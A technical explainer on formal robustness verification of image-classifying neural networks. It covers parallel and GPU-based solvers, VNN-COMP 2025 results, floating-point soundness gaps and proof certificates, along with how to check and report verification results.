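A query can also be split by rival class. A digit classifier fails if any of the nine other digits scores higher than the original, so each of nine processors can check one rival digit. Robustness is proven only if all nine queries return UNSAT, and a single SAT result provides a counterexample. The queries share the same input region and hidden layers, so computing the bounds on those layers once and copying them to every processor saves work.

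DLV can search its feature groups in parallel only if each search starts from the original image. If it carries the most damaging change from one group into the next, it has to finish searching each group before starting the next. In multi-path search, different processors could try different orders of the groups.

A verifier can also give each processor a different part of the perturbation region, or a different combination of phases for a few ReLUs. The processors can work independently, but sharing conflict clauses may help. Suppose a processor has fixed ReLU D as active and finds that A and C can't both be active. The conflict clause "A, C and D are never all active" then holds for every other processor working on the same region. If the processor is searching only half the region, its bounds depend on that half's pixel ranges, so the clause may be false in the other half.

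### What 1,024 processors buy

Suppose the search divides perfectly and each additional dimension multiplies the work by k. In the same time, P processors can then handle log P / log k more dimensions than one processor. For 1,024 processors, this gives:

| What one more dimension is | Factor k | Dimensions gained |
|---|---|---|
| A ReLU with two phases | 2 | 10 |
| A neuron with DLV's three values | 3 | 6.3 |
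| A changed pixel, at FocusBranch's measured rate on its smallest network | about 10 | 3 |
| A pixel with all 256 brightness levels | 256 | 1.25 |

A computer that runs an MNIST network a billion times per second can search DLV's full grid for up to 29 neurons in a day. In the same time, 1,024 such computers can search the grid for up to 35 neurons, but DLV selected as many as 150.

The search that Huang and colleagues actually ran would benefit much more from extra processors, because its work grows only in proportion to the number of feature groups. With 1,024 processors, it could cover about 1,024 times as many groups in the same time. Each processor would handle about four of the 4,000 groups in the VGG16 experiment. Parallel hardware therefore makes DLV much faster at finding failures, but barely extends the search needed to rule out every combination of changes.

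A user can estimate the benefit of renting more machines by first raising the time limit on one. If the work divides perfectly, 200 processors do in 10 seconds what one does in 2,000. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, that increase in time left most of the undecided images undecided. Using 200 processors instead would have achieved about the same, unless dividing the query also improved the order of the search.

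### Uneven pieces and lucky finds

The slowest piece determines when a proof is complete. Wu and colleagues give an example of two possible splits, one into pieces that take 10 and 300 seconds and the other into pieces that take 150 and 160. Both add up to 310 seconds of work, but on two processors the first split takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

Dividing a query can also create work. Wu and colleagues found that many splits leave one piece, and sometimes both, about as hard as the original. When both are, two processors take about as long as one would and use twice the computing time. Processors that exchange clauses also spend time sending them and checking ones that may be useless in their own piece, but without this exchange, several may work out the same contradiction separately.

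A search that ends in SAT can speed up by a factor greater than the number of processors. Suppose a region has four parts, each of which takes 100 minutes to search completely, and the only counterexample is five minutes into the fourth part. One processor that searches the parts in order finds it after 305 minutes. Four processors, each searching one part, find it after five minutes, 61 times as fast. If the counterexample were in the first part, four processors would be no faster than one.

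The gain is large because the single processor searched the parts in an unlucky order. If it switched between the four parts, spending a minute on each in turn, it would find the counterexample within 20 minutes. The order makes no difference for an UNSAT answer, which takes one processor 400 minutes and four processors 100 minutes.

### Split-and-conquer in Marabou

In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu and colleagues added a method called split-and-conquer to Marabou. The method first divides the query into as many pieces as there are processors and gives each piece a time limit of, for a network of 200 neurons, 20 seconds. If a piece times out, Marabou splits it into four, adds them to a queue and gives each a limit 1.5 times as long, here 30 seconds. It splits any of these that time out in the same way, with a limit of 45 seconds for the new pieces.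 Whenever a processor is free, it takes the next piece from the queue, so an easy piece doesn't leave it idle for long. The search ends as soon as one piece returns SAT, and the whole query is UNSAT if every piece is.

Because the time limits grow, Marabou doesn't keep cutting a hard query into tiny pieces that never get enough time. However, when a piece times out, the work on it is lost, because Marabou starts again from scratch on its parts. Wu and colleagues prove that with these settings fewer than a quarter of the solver calls in an UNSAT search time out. With eight initial pieces, if T calls time out, there are 8 + 4T calls in total, so T is always less than a quarter of the total. The share of computing time lost can be larger, because a call that times out uses its full limit, while a successful one may finish in a second.

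Marabou can split on an input or on a ReLU. To choose the ReLU, it uses a number called polarity. If bounds put a ReLU's input between a and b, with a below zero and b above it, then

    polarity = (a + b) / (b − a)

A range from −0.3 to 1.7 has a polarity of 0.7. The inactive half covers only the stretch from −0.3 to 0 and is probably much easier than the active half. A polarity of 0 suggests two equally hard halves, so Marabou picks the ReLU whose polarity is closest to 0. It considers only the 5% of undecided ReLUs nearest the input, because fixing an early neuron can tighten the bounds on many later ones.

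Polarity is quick to compute, but it can select the wrong ReLU. In the two-pixel query at radius 0.1375, h₁ has polarity 0 and h₂ has about −0.73, so the rule selects h₁, but only a split on h₂ completes the proof, as the search on that query showed.

A parallel preprocessing step compensates for this. For each undecided ReLU, Marabou runs the solver for up to two seconds on the phase with the shorter range, and if the answer is UNSAT, it fixes the other phase. In the two-pixel query, this step would rule out an active h₂ and complete the proof before the main search begins. Marabou can test different ReLUs on different processors within a round, and it repeats the round with the newly fixed phases until a round fixes no more. In a separate experiment with 32 cores, longer time limits fixed more ReLUs, but beyond eight seconds per ReLU the extra preprocessing was no longer worth the time.

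### One core against eight

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou on one core with split-and-conquer on eight, with a limit of one hour per query. The image queries came from two sources. One was a pair of taxiing networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, using 128 or 2,048 pixels and noise of up to 0.016. The other was three MNIST classifiers with 100, 200 and 400 ReLUs. Each MNIST query asked about only one wrong digit, so proving robustness for one image would take nine of them. The table gives the number of queries solved:

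| Queries | One core | Eight cores, input splits | Eight cores, ReLU splits | Eight cores, all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 |
| Taxiing (200) | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 |
| MNIST (300) | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 |

The runs in the last column use preprocessing and try the phase with the wider range first. They split inputs for ACAS Xu and ReLUs for the images.

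On images, eight cores that split the inputs solved fewer queries than one core without splitting. Under pixel noise, splitting the inputs leaves each piece about as hard as the original query, so the eight cores repeat each other's work. With ReLU splits, eight times the computing power solved 34% more MNIST queries. The gain from all techniques was largest on the 400-ReLU classifier, where solved queries rose from 30 to 65 out of 100.

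The number of solved queries says little about speed, but in some groups one core and eight cores solved equally many. The times below are totals for those groups, with ReLU splits:

| Group | Answer | One core | Eight cores | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (42 queries) | UNSAT | 18,254 s | 4,569 s | 4.0 |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 (42 queries) | UNSAT | 6,689 s | 2,205 s | 3.0 |
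| Taxiing, 2,048 pixels (11 queries) | SAT | 1,168 s | 370 s | 3.2 |
| Taxiing, 128 pixels (23 queries) | SAT | 3,423 s | 63 s | 54 |

The proofs ran three to four times as fast on eight cores, so about half the added computing power was lost. The 54-fold speed-up is well above the number of cores, which can happen when another processor starts close to a counterexample. Some of that speed-up may also come from polarity, which the one-core version didn't use.

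Eight cores helped little with UNSAT queries on the same 128-pixel network. One core solved 57 queries in 6,136 seconds, and eight cores solved 58 in 9,027 seconds. The additional query took at most 3,600 seconds, so if the other 57 were the same ones that one core solved, eight cores took at least 5,427 seconds on them, reducing the time by at most 12%.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method in the cloud with 4 to 1,000 workers, on five of the hardest UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu, a network with only five inputs. The running time fell steadily up to more than a hundred workers and levelled off at a few minutes. These runs split the inputs, which had failed on images, and the team left the behavior of ReLU splits with so many workers to future work. The experiment therefore supports the 2017 forecast for networks with few inputs. Searches over an image controlled by one perturbation parameter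 might also benefit, but searches over pixel noise probably would not.

### Thousands of subproblems in one batch

Bound propagation suits a graphics processor (GPU) because the verifier multiplies by the same network weights in every subproblem, and only the bounds and the straight lines that replace the ReLUs differ. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from −0.3 to 1.7, the upper line is 0.85z + 0.255 before a split. After the split, it is z in the active half and 0 in the inactive half. The verifier can put the slopes and constants of thousands of subproblems into one table and pass them through the network together.

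In one round of branch and bound, a verifier might split 4,096 open cases and compute lower limits on the margin for all 8,192 halves in a single batch. Thirteen levels of splitting can produce up to 8,192 cases, so the arithmetic for 1,024 processors also applies to GPUs, and a faster batch adds only a fixed number of levels to the search.

The simplex method is much harder to run this way. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, and subproblems usually differ in which steps they need and how many. In a batch, the subproblems that finished early would wait for the slowest.

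Simplex finds the exact minimum of a linear relaxation, whereas a single pass of bound propagation may give a looser limit. α,β-CROWN tightens its limits by using gradients to adjust the lines in many small steps, and by including the conditions from earlier splits. These operations also run in batches. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU bound propagation combined with branch and bound.

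Memory limits the size of a batch. One early layer of VGG16 has 3,211,264 neurons. Storing an upper and a lower bound for each, at four bytes per number, takes about 26 MB per subproblem. A GPU with 24 GB can therefore hold fewer than 1,000 subproblems, even with nothing else in memory. As a result, the largest networks benefit least from batching, and they also take the longest per case.

In 2019, Wenjie Ruan, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used a GPU to search for adversarial changes to a few pixels. Their method evaluates many altered images at once and gradually narrows the gap between upper and lower bounds on how many pixels an attacker must change.

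### The 2025 competition

The annual verification competition compares GPUs with ordinary processors at equal cost. In 2025 each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines: one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, one with 32 cores and an A10G GPU, or one with 8 cores and an older V100 GPU. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. Tools that answered within the limit earned no extra points for speed.

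Seven tools took part in the main track of 16 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional score.

| Place | Tool | Machine | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | GPU | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 64 cores | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| 4 | CORA | GPU | 987.2 | 1,872 |

The next three were NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. PyRAT beat two tools that ran on GPU machines, so a good algorithm on ordinary processors can make up for the lack of a GPU. But the ranking can't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the tools differ in too many other ways. On small networks, the choice of machine hardly mattered. The tool nnenum, which also ran on 64 ordinary cores, solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, as did α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

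Each of those ACAS Xu queries had a limit of 116 seconds. In 2017, Reluplex needed days of computing for one property and still timed out on four of the 45 networks. In 2020, Marabou completed proofs of the same property for 17 networks on one core and for up to 43 on eight cores, with an hour per query. Better algorithms and hardware both contributed to this progress on the same networks.

One benchmark consisted of 100 random 3SAT formulas translated into networks, much like the translation in the hardness proofs. The formulas had up to 100 variables, each of which became an input feature. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set 100 inputs to 0 or 1, and the first three verifiers avoided searching them one by one. Random formulas can be much easier than the hardest ones, so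 these results don't contradict the theory.

### How far the image proofs reach

The table below gives the share of queries that the three leading tools solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples. It uses the organisers' second evaluation, which accepts counterexamples within a rounding tolerance of one millionth.

| Images and network | Parameters | Permitted change | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
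|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and small photographs, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | not given | not given | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | not given | 100 s | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | not given | 100 s | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | L∞, 1/255 | 100 s | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
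| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | L∞, 1 to 15 | 480 s | 95.6% | – | – |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | e.g. 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | not given | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| MNIST with a learned shear | 0.3–0.9 million | limit on generator inputs | not given | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | one to all 150,528 values | not given | 100% | – | 77.8% |

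The number of parameters does not reliably predict which queries are hard. α,β-CROWN solves the lowest share of queries on the vision transformers, although they are the smallest networks in the table. Besides ReLUs, they contain operations, such as products of two varying quantities, that linear bounds enclose less tightly than ReLUs.

A query also counts as solved when the solver finds a counterexample, so a high share of solved queries doesn't mean that the networks are robust. On traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of 45 queries and proved robustness for none. The permitted change there is presumably measured in brightness levels out of 255. On the fully connected networks, 131 of its 153 answers were counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, it proved robustness for 100 of the 200 queries, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 open.

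The organisers' figures for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers understate how many images a verifier can handle, because the benchmark designers removed images that a simple bound computation could prove robust. The α,β-CROWN team designed all three benchmarks, which may have favoured its own tool, although the other teams also knew the networks in advance and could tune their settings.

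NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, more than α,β-CROWN, but at least 19 of those claims conflict with α,β-CROWN's results. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same queries, and 190 + 29 is 19 more than 200. In the evaluation with the rounding tolerance, NNV received exactly 19 penalties. One of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false claims.

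The VGG16 result comes closest to the goal of the DLV paper. α,β-CROWN completed 17 proofs and found one counterexample on the same network architecture for which DLV had searched selected grid points. The proofs cover every value in the region, including those between grid points. But some queries changed a single pixel and others all 150,528 colour values. The published total doesn't separate them, so we can't tell from it how large a change to the whole picture a verifier can rule out on a network this size.

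The camera-motion queries cover a movement of 0.01 mm or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the shaking of any camera on a moving robot. Solving 99% of them shows that the verifier can handle a network with millions of parameters when the picture hardly changes. Covering a useful range of movement would require either a much larger region or a very large number of tiny ones. For example, covering one degree in steps of 0.0005 degrees takes 2,000 queries per image. These queries are independent, so 2,000 processors could run them at the same time, but adding a second angle would raise the number to four million.

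The seventh competition took place at a symposium in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, according to VNN-COMP. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced procedures similar to those of previous years. The total scores still can't measure progress between years, because each is relative to that year's best tool. A fair comparison needs the same queries, time limits and machines, and Kaulen and colleagues proposed dedicated benchmarks for this purpose.

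## Checking a counterexample, a proof or a timeout

A verifier's answer needs checking because the verifier works on a mathematical copy of the classifier and is a complicated program that may contain bugs. Anyone can test a counterexample within seconds by running the real network on it. Confirming a proof takes far more work, and a timeout leaves open whether a counterexample exists.

### Testing a counterexample

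The solver treats pixel values as real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Checking a counterexample therefore starts with rounding it, which can undo the class change.

If both pixels of the original image have brightness level 128 and each may change by up to 0.151, the solver can return the image (0.6529, 0.3510) as a counterexample for the two-pixel classifier with the margin 0.3 − h₁ − h₂. Its pixels differ by 0.3019, so the margin is −0.0019 and the class changes. On the scale of an image file, the two values are 166.49 and 89.51, which round to 166 and 90. The rounded pixels differ by 76/255, or 0.298, so the margin is +0.002 and the classifier returns the original class. The SAT answer was correct for real numbers, but 166 and 90 are the most extreme levels that the region allows, so no image file in the region changes the class.

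Rounding can also push an image out of the region. A limit of 0.1 equals 25.5 brightness levels, so a pixel may go from 128 to 153.5. Rounding that up to 154 gives a change of 26 levels, or 0.102. Rounding towards the original image avoids this and moves each pixel by less than one level. In the two-pixel classifier, this changes the margin by less than 2/255, or about 0.008. If the query requires m ≤ −0.008 instead of m ≤ 0, any counterexample will still be a counterexample after rounding. But an UNSAT answer to the stricter query doesn't prove robustness, because that query leaves out images with a margin between −0.008 and 0.

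For haze or brightness perturbations, it is better to take the parameter from the solver's answer, apply it to the original photograph with ordinary image software, and then round the pixel values. This also exposes spurious counterexamples.

The rounded image then has to go through the deployed network, including any resizing and rescaling the product applies to its input. The solver's record of the scores is not enough. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools submitted counterexamples with scores that were missing or differed from the network's output. They discarded all the submitted scores and reran the network on the submitted inputs.

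Finally, someone has to compare the image with the original to confirm that it lies in the region. A person who doesn't know the network's answer should also label it, because the region may contain images that people would label differently from the original. An image that passes these checks is an adversarial perturbation, even if the verifier has bugs.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

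An UNSAT answer is harder to check because there is no image to run through the network. It also applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, usually float32, and rounds after every operation.

A property that holds for a formula can fail in the program that computes it, because the program rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use instead of a sigmoid. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

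The order of operations also affects the result. In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Graphics processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

These differences have produced real counterexamples to "verified" networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had called robust and darkened each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the image with the smallest margin in the perturbation region and made tiny random changes to it to try to make the network, running in PyTorch, assign another class. They tested 32 MNIST images and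 32 CIFAR-10 images on five of PyTorch's methods for computing convolutional layers, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases on the fastest method, which also rounds least accurately, and in 8 to 18 of 64 on each of the others.

The attack requires an image whose smallest margin is almost zero, and most proofs leave a larger one. In the two-pixel classifier with the original image (0.5, 0.5), the binary search that locates the threshold to within 0.001 ends with a proof at a radius of about 0.1492. The margin there is at least 0.0016, more than ten thousand times the rounding error of the few float32 operations. A search that narrowed the radius down to the last digit would lose this protection.

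In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much this matters for ordinary image files. Murray used a certifier based on Lipschitz bounds, not an SMT solver, but its guarantee also assumes real arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, Murray searched the 8-bit images around every certified test image and found none that the float32 network classified differently. When pixels could take any float32 value, there were counterexamples, but only around specially chosen images and at radii of about 0.000002 or less.

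The result changed when Murray altered the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract it again in the output layer. In real arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But float32 numbers just below 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.02 and then subtracting it gives 0. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of them, Murray found an 8-bit counterexample within the certified distance. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images.

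A malicious supplier can also hide a fault that appears only on certain machines. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity added a neuron to an MNIST network that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is large enough that the result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but rounds to 0 in 32-bit. The neuron's output switched the fault on or off. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including several from the CROWN family, missed this kind of fault when the deployed network used a different precision from the verifier. In another version, the fault depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, that network was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten. All ten configurations detected that fault, but none detected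 a version triggered by fewer orders of addition. That version's fault never activated on the machines tested.

### Closing the gap between the formula and the machine

For a normally trained network, a simple precaution is to require a positive safety margin. The user compares the network's float32 scores with 64-bit scores on many images, then changes the last line of the query from m ≤ 0 to, for example, m ≤ 0.001, so that UNSAT means every margin exceeds 0.001. Jia and Rinard warn that this buffer guarantees nothing, because nobody has proved that rounding errors stay below it throughout the region.

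A guarantee requires a proven limit on the rounding error. Murray developed one for Lipschitz certification. Applying it reduced the share of test images proved robust from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Measuring part of the error in advance with a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. Most verifiers have no comparable limit. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume that the network runs in real arithmetic.

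SMT solvers can model floating-point arithmetic exactly, and tools for checking ordinary software already do. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so exact checking of an image network isn't feasible yet. *TorchLean* (2026) provides a bit-by-bit model of float32 for the proof assistant Lean, but doesn't establish that a particular chip matches the model.

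Changing the network may be easier. If all its weights and neuron values are whole-number multiples of fixed steps, the program can round away any small error, so the verifier and the machine compute exactly the same result. Binarised networks, such as the traffic-sign classifiers in the competition, are an extreme case. But developers have to accept the restriction before training, and Jia and Rinard note that robust training for such networks has received much less study.

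### Proof certificates

An UNSAT answer can also be wrong because of a bug or a rounding error in the verifier. To guard against this, a version of Marabou records a proof certificate, which a separate and much simpler program can check without repeating the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the certificate as a tree with one branch for each side of every case split. Each leaf holds a list of multipliers, one for each equation in the query. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum contradicts the bounds on the variables.

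The earlier proof for the two-pixel query at a radius of 0.1375, which splits on h₂, shows how this works. Both branches use the equation for the margin:

    m + h₁ + h₂ = 0.3

The failure condition requires m ≤ 0. If h₂ is inactive, it is 0, and h₁ is at most 0.275. The left side is then at most 0.275, so it can't equal 0.3. The multiplier is 1 for this equation and 0 for all the others.

If h₂ is active, the checker needs a tighter bound on h₁. Adding the equations for z₁ and z₂ cancels x₂ and leaves z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 1.2, which is at most 0.075. Since z₂ is at least 0 in this branch, z₁ is at most 0.075, and so is h₁. The certificate stores this step as a lemma with its own multipliers. h₂ is also at most 0.075, so the left side of the margin equation is at most 0.15, which is another contradiction. The checker verifies both contradictions and confirms that the two branches cover both phases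 of h₂.

Real certificates are very large because Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, in case it is used later in the proof. Isac and colleagues remove the superfluous ones. When a branch closes, their program traces which lemmas were used to derive the contradiction, then tests whether the contradiction would still hold without some of them. In the active branch above, the left side falls short of 0.3 by 0.15, so a lemma is unnecessary if dropping it raises the left side by less than that. The lemma about h₁ has to stay because dropping it would restore the older bound of 0.275, which would raise the left side by 0.2.

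The table gives averages for two of the six benchmarks, obtained with the variant that also accounts for dependencies between lemmas across the whole tree. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists.

| | ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | MNIST, 1,750 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof size before | 302,021 | 49,202 |
| Proof size after | 53,145 | 11,550 |
| Time to check the proof before | 66 s | 1,633 s |
| Time to check the proof after | 8 s | 365 s |
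| Time to solve a query before | 266 s | 1,278 s |
| Time to solve a query after | 288 s | 1,406 s |

On average, checking an MNIST proof before minimisation took longer than solving a query. Each of these queries covered only one wrong digit. With two equations per ReLU, each list for the MNIST network has about 3,500 numbers, so an average certificate would take roughly 1.4 GB at eight bytes per number. Many of the numbers are zero, which reduces the space needed.

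Marabou can run out of memory before it finishes a query. On 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 16 GB limit, the original version completed 82 UNSAT proofs and ran out of memory 57 times. A version that deleted lemmas not used to derive any contradiction completed 107 proofs and never ran out of memory, although 29 queries timed out.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving a smaller network safe instead. Their method merges neurons with similar bounds and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with a range. In the paper's example, three neurons together contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, so the smaller network drops them and adds an unknown number from that range. The certificate then needs a proof that the smaller network is safe and a proof that its possible outputs include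 every output of the original. Any fast verifier can do the initial search, and Marabou has to record a proof only once the answer is UNSAT. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller certificates but hadn't implemented or measured the method when they published it.

A valid certificate confirms only that the formula has no solution. If the user entered the wrong radius or left out a rival class, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A certificate for real arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

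### After a timeout

Neither a timeout nor running out of memory is evidence of safety. The next step that takes the least compute is to attack the deployed network within the same region, from many starting points. If the attack finds a misclassified image, the query is settled; otherwise it remains undecided.

After a timeout, the user can shrink the region and run the solver again. Suppose the solver times out at an L∞ radius of 0.04 but proves robustness at 0.02, and an attack finds a counterexample at 0.05. The smallest adversarial change then lies between 0.02 and 0.05, which is more useful to know than the "unknown" result at 0.04.

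Using fewer perturbation parameters also makes the search easier, but a proof then covers fewer perturbations. For example, a proof for brightness alone doesn't rule out an adversarial combination of brightness and noise. It is still useful if brightness was the actual concern and noise was included only as a precaution.

An unfinished search may also contain partial results worth reporting. If the solver has ruled out seven of the nine wrong digits, the classifier can't label any image in the region as one of those seven. If the solver has divided a range of haze levels into 1,024 pieces and proved 900 of them safe, the user can report the levels in those 900 pieces as safe. When the solver splits on ReLU phases, the share of closed branches is much less informative, because one open branch may contain a large part of the region or no image at all.

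### What to report

A robustness proof for one photograph doesn't apply to others, but running the verifier on a random sample gives an estimate of how often it can find a proof. If it proves robustness for 90 out of 100 randomly chosen images, the share it could prove among all images from the same source is probably between 83% and 94%. That estimate doesn't extend to photographs from another camera or another country.

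The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of change. A network that withstands noise of 0.02 may fail when the camera tilts, and a proof for uniform haze doesn't cover rain. If the search kept some pixels or neurons fixed, as DLV did with most of the neurons in its starting layer, the result doesn't cover changes to those. Retraining, compressing or converting the network to another number format creates a new network, which needs its own proof.

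A reader can judge a result only if the report states what the verifier checked and under which conditions. The entries below are invented, but they show the level of detail needed:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Images | 200 test images, chosen at random before the first run |
| Region | L∞ radius 0.02 on pixel values from 0 to 1, clipped to that range; all pixels may change |
| Network version | Version 3.1, with a checksum of the weights file and the preprocessing steps |
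| Arithmetic | Proofs assume real arithmetic; the deployed network uses float32 on a named processor and library version |
| Solver | Name, version and settings; whether a separate program checked the proofs |
| Time limit | One hour and 16 GB per image on eight processor cores |
| Misclassified before any change | 12 images (6%) |
| Proved robust | 118 images (59%) |
| Violated | 41 images (20.5%), all confirmed as 8-bit files on the deployed network |
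| Undecided | 29 images (14.5%), including timeouts and memory failures |

On CIFAR-10, Murray's real-arithmetic certifier proved 46.1% of the test images robust and attacks broke at least 33.4%, leaving 20.5% undecided. The undecided share rises to about 34% with the limit on float32 rounding errors, even after the 64-bit measurements.

Leaving out undecided images makes a network look safer than the evidence supports. In the invented example, the verifier proved robustness for 59% of all images, which is 74% of the images with a definite answer.
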